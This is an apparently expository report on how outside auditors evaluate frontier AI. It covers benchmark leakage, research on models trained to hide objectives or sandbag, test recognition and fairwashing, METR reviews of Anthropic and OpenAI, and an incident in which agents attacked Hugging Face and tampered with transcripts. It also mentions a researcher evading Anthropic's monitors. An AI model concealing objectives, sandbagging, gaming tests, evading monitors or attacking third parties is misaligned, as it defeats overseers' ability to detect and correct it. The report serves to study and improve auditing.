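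None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. The held-out problems allow a rough check, because a model that had learned the answers should do better on the problems OpenAI could see. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, on the three easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On the hardest tier, it solved 25% of those OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar result on the hardest tier for an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 18% of the problems OpenAI had and 50% of the others.

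The results on the hardest tier therefore show no sign of a leak. The easier tiers are less reassuring because the gap there is in the direction a leak would produce. Epoch held out only 53 solutions in those tiers, so it would usually fail to detect a real advantage of ten points. The comparison also assumes that the two groups of problems are equally hard, and the results on the hardest tier give some reason to doubt that.

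Epoch promised to disclose sponsorship and access from the outset in future, and its results pages now state OpenAI's role. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By then, people had been quoting scores for a year and a half on questions that almost nobody outside Epoch and OpenAI could read. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the new version, released in June, for which Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark.

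### What to report and what to keep back

Researchers have proposed several standards for reporting evaluations. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that every report cover six subjects: who the auditors were, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. It also suggests that the report justify its methods and state its assumptions and limitations.

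They scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on these nine points, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The average was 0.86. Reports did reasonably well on what the auditors tested, at 1.25, but averaged only 0.35 on access and 0.15 on how the auditors were chosen and paid. The seven reports by outside evaluators (the UK government's AI institute and the research groups METR and Apollo Research) were not much better than the thirteen by developers, averaging about 0.98 compared with 0.80. None of the seven scored anything for how the auditors were chosen and paid, even though a report could get full marks by explaining that it had no safeguards there.

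STREAM, a standard published in 2025, covers only the chemical and biological tests in developers' model reports. It is meant to help developers present these tests clearly and to help outsiders judge whether a report contains enough detail to assess them. Full publication would be most dangerous for these tests, because their questions may contain instructions for making a weapon.

The Canadian guidance accepts that problem and recommends "practicing selective disclosure." ISED advises evaluators to be as open as possible by default, but to withhold dangerous test material, ways to bypass safeguards, and questions that might end up in training data. It distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who may need every detail to fix the model. Even when evaluators withhold the questions, they should explain how they wrote and checked them,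 perhaps with invented examples. This differs from leaving out an embarrassing result, because readers know what is missing and why.

Keeping test questions secret has a drawback, as the errors in FrontierMath show, and it offers limited protection. To test a closed model, an evaluator normally has to send the questions to the company's own servers, so a question is fully secret only until its first use. Publishing the questions is still worse for most tests, because developers can train on them and statistical tests for contamination often miss it. ISED suggests that impartial third parties keep a large part of each test private and compare scores on the private and public parts. For this comparison to work, the third party should assign questions to the two parts at random and keep hundreds of them private, so that chance and differences in difficulty can't easily hide a leak.

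New questions are another remedy. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test that uses old software flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen those flaws before, so it built a version from flaws found between June and August 2026. On the new version, Astra scored 39.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer flaws may simply be harder to exploit, but anyone deciding how far to trust Astra's perfect score should know about the lower one.

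In mathematics, testers can evaluate a model without an answer key. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, chose 68 problems that were unsolved in August 2026 and required a proof that the Lean software can check. The questions can be public because nobody had an answer to leak. Epoch AI gives each model one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and has published some of the proofs with full records of the models' work. In the first evaluation, Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). The set will become less useful as people publish solutions, and 17 of the problems have already been solved.

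## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

Anyone who can send questions to a model can rerun a benchmark on it. Finding a fault the developer has not reported is harder and may require access to the model's internals or training data. Researchers can measure how much this access helps by planting a fault in a model, giving auditors different kinds of access, and seeing which auditors find it.

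### A model with a hidden objective

The best-known experiment is the auditing game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to pursue an objective it would not admit to, and four teams tried to identify that objective. The model's symptoms included putting chocolate into every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions, according to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, which reports a later round of the game.

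The hidden objective was to get high scores from the reward model, a program that rates a language model's answers during training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues reproduced the training with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these quirks and to conceal this. The finished model also exploited five quirks left out of the second stage, so it seems to have learned a general objective and not just the specific habits it was trained on.

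*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in the original game found the objective. Those three could inspect the model's weights and search its training data. Goyal and colleagues note that the losing team could only query the model. This suggests that access helped, but four teams are a tiny sample. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the chance that it would be the one that could only query the model was still one in four. The winners also had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show which of the two mattered.

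To overcome the small sample, Anthropic replaced the people with AI agents, which can play the same game many times without remembering the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data found the objective in 13% of runs. It often fixated on an early hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to its success. Anthropic had developed the agent on the same game, so these rates may be too high.

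The training data was unusually helpful because it contained documents describing the quirks. An auditor who noticed the chocolate could search the data for it and find an explanation. Few real faults are likely to come with a written account of their cause, so the game probably overstates what a search of ordinary training data would reveal.

The game may also understate what black-box auditors can do. Marks and colleagues had the model continue a passage about "the assistant" in the third person, and 11.4% of the samples revealed something about the quirks. In the replication, this method almost never worked after the model had been trained to conceal its objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues did find an internal feature that became active whenever the model exploited a quirk, whether by adding needless decimal places or by recommending films. They didn't run a game with human teams,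 so nobody knows whether that feature would have led auditors to the objective.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

AuditBench covers more kinds of faults, with 14 behaviours planted across 56 models. They include flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and a habit of giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted each behaviour by training Llama 3.3 70B either on examples of it or on documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit to it. An AI agent investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

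With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Three tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0% without access to the model's internals. They used a second AI model to supply a wide variety of prompts, and they made the audited model produce unusual kinds of text, for example by writing the start of its answer or having it write the user's next message. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than chat.

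The white-box tools were less useful. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models trained more strongly against confessing, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. One tool, which altered the model's activations to make it more honest, often led it to confess to faults it didn't have. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind beat chat by more than about two points.

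Despite these results, a model's internals may still contain useful information. In one case, a white-box tool pointed to features about the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a good clue, because the planted behaviour was to fake solutions to impossible programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a better investigator might have used the clue. The most successful black-box tools, meanwhile, require control over the raw text that the model receives, which a chat product doesn't normally offer.

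Auditors face a different problem when a model sandbags, or deliberately does badly on tests. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team of three or four people chose the models and tests to make detection as hard as possible. To win outright, the auditors had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every harmless one, and support each accusation with reasonably clear evidence. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

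A model that makes no effort to hide is much easier to catch, so how much access an auditor needs depends a great deal on how well the model conceals its fault. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic openly, and flagged neither of two harmless ones.

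### Trading access for data and computing power

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published experiments that measured how much model access, the number of queries, and computing power each help an auditor. When a company refuses to open up its model, an auditor may still be able to get more queries or computing power.

The researchers train a small neural network, called a probe, to carry out the audit. It takes whatever the auditor is allowed to see and produces a verdict, such as the probability that an answer is a lie. The researchers know the correct verdict for every example, so they can train the probe on some examples and score it on others.

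They then choose several levels of each resource and train a probe at every combination. For lie detection, they used eight levels of access, seven amounts of data and five sizes of probe, for 280 combinations per language model, and ran each combination 64 times. Let P(a, n, c) be the score with access a, n queries and a probe of c parameters. A level curve connects combinations with the same P, like a contour line on a map. If a curve connects high access and few queries with low access and many queries, an auditor can trade one for the other. If it runs parallel to the axis for some resource, more of that resource doesn't change the score.

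The main results are below. For the fairness task, the figures are reductions in the error of the estimated gap. For the other two tasks, they refer to AUC, which researchers also use for membership inference. Guessing scores an AUC of 0.5.

| Task | Models audited | Effect of more access | Effect of more data | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 0.01–0.03 | 0.04–0.10, for larger probes | 0.02–0.10 |
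| Detecting manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | From 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Little |
| Detecting lies | 4 large language models | 0.13 from the first hidden layer, at most 0.01 from each further one | About 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | At most 0.035 |

A classifier in these experiments gives a yes-or-no answer, as a program for screening loan applications might. The fairness gap is the difference between two groups in the share of yes answers:

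Δ = |share of yes in group 1 − share of yes in group 0|

An auditor can calculate the difference between the two groups' rates of yes answers from the outputs alone, so it mostly needs more outputs. If it asks n questions, half about each group, and both groups get a yes about half the time, the standard error of a simple comparison is 1/√n. That is 50 percentage points with 4 questions and 10 points with 100. The probes can improve on this comparison by learning from other classifiers, but they can't make 4 answers as informative as 100.

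In the manipulation task, the developer secretly runs the model on a different input and reports the result as the answer to the auditor's question. For example, the model might reject an applicant, but the developer reports the model's acceptance of a similar applicant. Goyal and colleagues chose substitute inputs on which the model was about as confident as on the original. A probe given only the yes-or-no answer scored 0.50, regardless of the number of queries. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, and access to the last hidden layer added 0.06. The first hidden layer added another 0.05, probably because it keeps more information about the input the model actually received.

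Careless manipulation is far easier to detect. When the researchers simply picked the nearest input with the opposite answer as a substitute, the model's confidence on the substitutes was unusually low, and its raw score alone was enough for near-perfect detection. The access an auditor needs therefore depends on the skill of the company being audited, which the auditor doesn't know in advance.

For the third task, the researchers used an existing collection of answers from versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. A user asks whether a statement is true, and a hidden instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe receives the question and the answer but not the instruction. With more access, it also receives a summary of the probabilities the model assigned to its words, and then up to six hidden layers, starting near the output.

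The table below gives average scores for the largest probe, where a transcript is one question and its answer.

| Model | Word probabilities, 3,000 transcripts | One hidden layer, 100 transcripts | One hidden layer, 180 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.884 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.952 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.952 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.987 |

An auditor who is refused access to a hidden layer can sometimes make up for it with more transcripts. For Mistral, word probabilities with 3,000 transcripts give a score of about 0.88, roughly the same as one hidden layer with 180, so the auditor needs about 17 times as many transcripts. For Gemma, the auditor needs about 30 times as many to match the score from one hidden layer with 100 transcripts. For Llama and Qwen, more transcripts don't make up for the missing layer within the range tested, because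 3,000 without it give a lower score than 100 with it. Averaged over the four models, the score is 0.90 for 3,000 transcripts without a hidden layer, 0.92 for 100 with one, and 0.98 for 3,000 with one.

The trade would be harder in practice than in these experiments, where every transcript comes labeled as honest or a lie. A company can easily let an auditor ask more questions, but someone still has to determine which answers are lies.

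Access beyond the first hidden layer seems to add very little in this task. Mistral's scores kept rising with deeper layers, but mostly because the main probes read a compressed version of each layer. A simpler probe that read the first layer in full scored 0.994 on Mistral, compared with 0.997 for all six layers.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new kind, a user stated a harmful purpose and asked a multiple-choice question, and the model gave a different answer from its usual one. On these lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral were no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts often made the probes worse at detecting new kinds of lies, perhaps because they learned details specific to the original kind. A regulator who saw only the 0.99 score would greatly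 overestimate what the auditor could detect.

### Is black-box access insufficient?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors who can only query a model will miss too much. Nobody can try every possible input, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they can't tell whether a response comes from the model or the filters around it. A developer who knows the test can also correct the model's answers to the test questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

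The manipulation experiment strongly supports the last point, since yes-or-no answers alone gave the probe no usable information. The sandbagging game supports the broader argument, and the hidden-objective game does so more weakly. But for the fairness gap, an auditor would gain more from extra queries than from the model's internals, and the best tools on AuditBench were black-box. Neither AuditBench nor Goyal and colleagues tested fine-tuning or attacks that use the model's gradients, which are among the main reasons Casper and colleagues give for white-box access, so these experiments leave a large part of their case untested.

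Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, go further and describe most black-box evaluation as "effectively asking a machine whether it is safe". They argue that evaluators who inspect a model's internals can find harmful capabilities regardless of how a company deploys it. The lie-detection results give some reason to doubt this, because probes that read the internals depended heavily on the setting they were trained in.

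*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which Sarah Cen wrote with Rohan Alur before she worked on the November experiments, argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. This is compatible with the view that rigorous audits need more. One of its arguments is that the answers in a black-box audit are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but that is true only if the company gives auditors the same system as everyone else.

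### Gaming a test

In research on algorithmic discrimination, fairwashing means making a biased system look fair. The simplest method is to give auditors different answers from everyone else, which a company can do if it recognizes an auditor's account or an unusual pattern of questions. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that companies can also mislead auditors with a biased sample of decisions if they are allowed to publish the data meant to prove the system fair.

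Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and approves 600 from the first and 400 from the second. An auditor asks for 400 records from each group. The lender picks 200 approvals and 200 refusals from each, so the 20-percentage-point gap in approval rates disappears from the sample. Every record is genuine, so checking them individually would not reveal the selection. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes methods that also keep the chosen sample close to the original data, which makes the selection harder to notice. The auditor could avoid this by drawing the sample at random from the complete records, but that requires access to them.

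Auditors can check for altered answers using information that the company doesn't control, such as a private set of cases with known correct answers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) suggests comparing the answers given to the auditor with those from a second, trusted source, even if the two don't match perfectly. For a chatbot, that source might be ordinary customers who agree to share their conversations. This wouldn't require access to the model's internals, but the auditor would need many comparisons because a chatbot's answers vary anyway.

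A language model may also recognize a test and behave better than usual, even if the company is honest. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) studied audits in which an AI agent invents a programming job and watches whether the model cheats. They showed another AI model one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and asked it to pick out the audit. Guessing at random, it would choose wrong half the time. It chose wrong only 4.6% of the time when the agent had invented the audit from scratch, and 32.8% of the time when the agent had been given real system prompts, tool definitions and code.

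The more realistic audits did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. The model may not have been adjusting its behaviour, or the audits may still have been too easy to recognize. Real materials also helped much less when the scenario was suspicious. In one test, the model learned that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. These audits almost never passed for real use at first. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and then adding real materials raised it only to 19.3%.

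### What the experiments leave out

The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation tasks take five numbers as input and have 865 weights each, while the largest language model in the lie-detection task has 72 billion. The fairness result should carry over fairly well to larger systems because it follows from how the gap is defined. There is less reason to expect the manipulation result to carry over, because a chatbot's answer runs to hundreds of words and contains far more clues about the question than a yes or no does. Black-box auditors might therefore do better than guessing, but Goyal and colleagues did not test this.

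Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind changes only a small, interpretable part of a model's internal representations, whereas a fault that developed throughout training might be more diffuse. Their agent also had advance information that a fault existed and could make ten guesses. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is a fault, and a company would be unlikely to accept a report in which nine of ten accusations were wrong. Success rates in these games are therefore useful for comparing tools but are poor estimates of how often an audit would catch a real problem.

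Hardly anyone has tested the value of access to documents and staff. The hidden-objective game included training data, and Kissane and colleagues gave their agent real code and prompts. But none of these experiments compared auditors with and without access to the developer's internal test results or interviews with its employees. Goyal and colleagues suggest adding documentation and logs to their grid. That would be difficult with a planted fault, because the researchers would also have to fabricate convincing records. For now, the best evidence on this kind of access comes from the few reviewers whom companies have allowed inside.

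## Outside reviewers with confidential access

AI companies have given a few outside reviewers access to documents and staff that they keep from everyone else. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has published at least seven such reviews since 2025. The reviews differ in what METR's staff saw, who set the questions and how much the company could cut. Readers need to know those terms to judge the findings.

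### METR's first reviews

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions its models might take of their own accord that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low but not negligible. It gave METR drafts with and without redactions, so METR's staff could see exactly what would be withheld from the public. They asked for more evidence, and Anthropic shared further unpublished material in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review were revised several times as a result, and METR eventually agreed with the conclusion. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted version.

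A reviewer in this position assesses an argument that the lab has chosen to make. METR, for example, could look for holes in Anthropic's argument but did not choose what it covered.

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) judged the evidence for this inadequate. Some of it came from an internal survey about use of the model, which METR thought showed little because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. An ordinary reader could hardly have caught this mistake, because Anthropic had published only a summary of the results. METR further objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully.

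METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions in the February report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). But Anthropic had relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of faster research, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. The number of redactions can therefore greatly understate how much readers are missing, because it doesn't count evidence that was never in the report.

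For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR ran its own assessment instead of reviewing a company's. Over one month, it examined the risk of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI escaping their developers' control. METR stated that none of the four companies had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions, apart from cuts it noted in the text.

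A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the researcher, acting as an AI model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to evade them. The test required inside access, and its result gives rivals little they could use.

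### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then asked for an outside analysis. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), sets out the terms in some detail.

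The investigation was originally planned for two days. In their first report, the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back for two more days. In their second, they pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them again and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. By the end they had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. The three investigators could not read all of this, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

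OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13. Nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave only July 7 to 13 as the scope. The seven agreed questions covered what the agents did, how they collaborated and reasoned, and how they tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The terms excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's handling of its investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat. The public therefore got a detailed independent account of the agents' behaviour but had to rely on OpenAI's account of what the company had done wrong and what it would change. OpenAI published its own 37-page report the same day, but the investigators had not seen it and did not check its claims.

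OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than a hundred passages of raw reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. They stated on the first page that, apart from cuts noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI also commented on the draft more generally, and METR corrected it and edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. A statement about redactions doesn't cover changes like these, and readers can't see them.

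METR took no payment for the inquiry, though it used roughly $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models. It admitted in a footnote that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry had affected its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stood by its conclusions, but the footnote is good evidence that a reviewer who depends on further invitations will feel some pressure even when unpaid.

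On the web forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes, and suggested that lawmakers require it for serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also wants more access, with investigators able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Searching the training data would help explain why the agents behaved as they did, which the July inquiry could not establish from a few days of transcripts.

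### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In the autumn, METR studied the broader question of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and on November 5 it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 27 weeks of one person's work, compared with fewer than four at OpenAI's offices. The team at Anthropic held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR again took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze the data.

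METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized this as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, and left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. The omission matters because a company can improve faster at tasks with a clear right answer than at the rest of a researcher's job.

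The main measurement came from Anthropic's own capabilities index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number for each model. METR estimated that the best score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a poor guide to ability and 1.4 the less trustworthy estimate. An outsider can't easily tell which explanation is right, and the answer greatly affects how alarming the result is.

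METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the earlier one.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR said it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

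Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read METR as implying that it had a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) That may be right, but METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it, so the hidden evidence may not all point the same way.

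### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had already given the public its own answer in its 186-page August risk report, which was fairly frank about some embarrassing matters. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month failure of safeguards meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explained. Anthropic also wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ..."

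METR had also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public one. In the private report, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used numbers from the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

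The public sentence accurately summarized Anthropic's best guess, and the company had some reason to think the guess was too high. But nobody can measure the speed of research to within two percent, and METR's interval for the related benchmark trend was 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic left out its doubts and reported a plain "not yet", although the estimate could easily have fallen on either side of two. This is a very mild form of selective disclosure, and nobody could have spotted it without the private text.

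In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, METR agreed that Anthropic's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The day after the public report appeared, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but "with noticeably less conviction". Anthropic's best tests had saturated, meaning that its models now did too well on them for the scores to be informative. A careful reader could see from the public report that Anthropic was less sure than in February, but not that it thought it might already have passed a factor of two.

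### What public models could have shown

An outsider looking for the acceleration using only released models could not reproduce Anthropic's index. Anthropic adapted it from an index that Epoch AI publishes, and Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public dataset. But it uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. An outsider had to make a separate estimate, which might not have measured the same thing.

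Public scores show that progress has sped up over a longer period. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that three of four measures rose faster than a straight line fitted to the data since 2023. The best explanation was that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, had been improving two to three times as fast as other models. Several other curves also fitted the data well, so Epoch could not give a precise rate. Reasoning models also arrived partway through METR's comparison period, which began in March 2024. Epoch's finding is therefore compatible with either a further doubling since October 2025 or no further doubling.

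Mowshowitz argues that for the past year the public models were consistent with either a lasting speedup in progress or a single large jump, Claude Mythos, with the rate otherwise unchanged. He never believed the second explanation but considered it a valid reading until METR added Anthropic's internal models, which he thinks rule it out. Adding those models raised the headline estimate only from about 1.7, which Anthropic had already published in the system card for one of its Haiku models, to about 1.9.

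The two accounts look the same after one year but soon diverge. The table below measures progress in years at the old rate and assumes the jump was worth 0.9 years.

| Years since October 2025 | Old rate throughout | One jump, then the old rate | 1.9 times the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 5.7 |

Someone planning for 2028 would badly want to know which column to use, and a year of public releases could not settle it.

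Public models can also mislead because of when companies release them. If outsiders always see a model six months after the company has it, they still measure the right rate of progress, only six months late. If the delay grows by two months over a year, they see only ten months of progress in twelve. A true acceleration of 1.9 then looks like 1.9 × 10/12, or about 1.6. Companies can have the same effect by never releasing their best models. According to The Next Web, the August report mentioned one unreleased model, known only as Model 2, that Anthropic had no plans to release.

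Outsiders had even less evidence about the cause. Progress can speed up because a company buys more chips or hires more people, and Anthropic keeps its computing figures private. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, started from Anthropic's published statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean eight times as much research. But Kwa tried several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, which is a strong assumption about AI-written code, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him. Even if he was right, researchers who are twice as productive may not improve models twice as fast, because their experiments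 still need computing power.

Revenue is another public trace, but it is easy to misread. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. Total growth would have sped up even if neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's had, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic was becoming a larger share of the total.

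Well-informed people therefore reached quite different conclusions from public information. Mowshowitz says the November result barely surprised him, and that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The public still has little more than METR's verdict on whether the acceleration will continue. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent it, but Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis.

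### The argument over what to publish

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic argued for withholding some information about its safety work because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, like details of computing and training. Its solution is to give evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Anthropic gave METR a narrower reason for the November redactions: they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

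Anthropic has a reasonable case for withholding details that would help competitors. If AI research is already moving dangerously fast, teaching competitors how Anthropic does it would make matters worse, as well as harming Anthropic. But nearly any detailed evidence about the speed of research might help a competitor, so this reason hardly limits what the company can cut.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But according to BNN Bloomberg's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), a Reuters report based on two people familiar with the talks, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. They worried that evaluators might take one company's secrets to another, so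 they discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Such a bar would make it harder to repeat an exercise like the Frontier Risk Report, which covered four companies in the same month. An employee in the room might also make other staff less candid. But the fear of leaks has some basis. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents in August. In March, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of its system that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case. It called both near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

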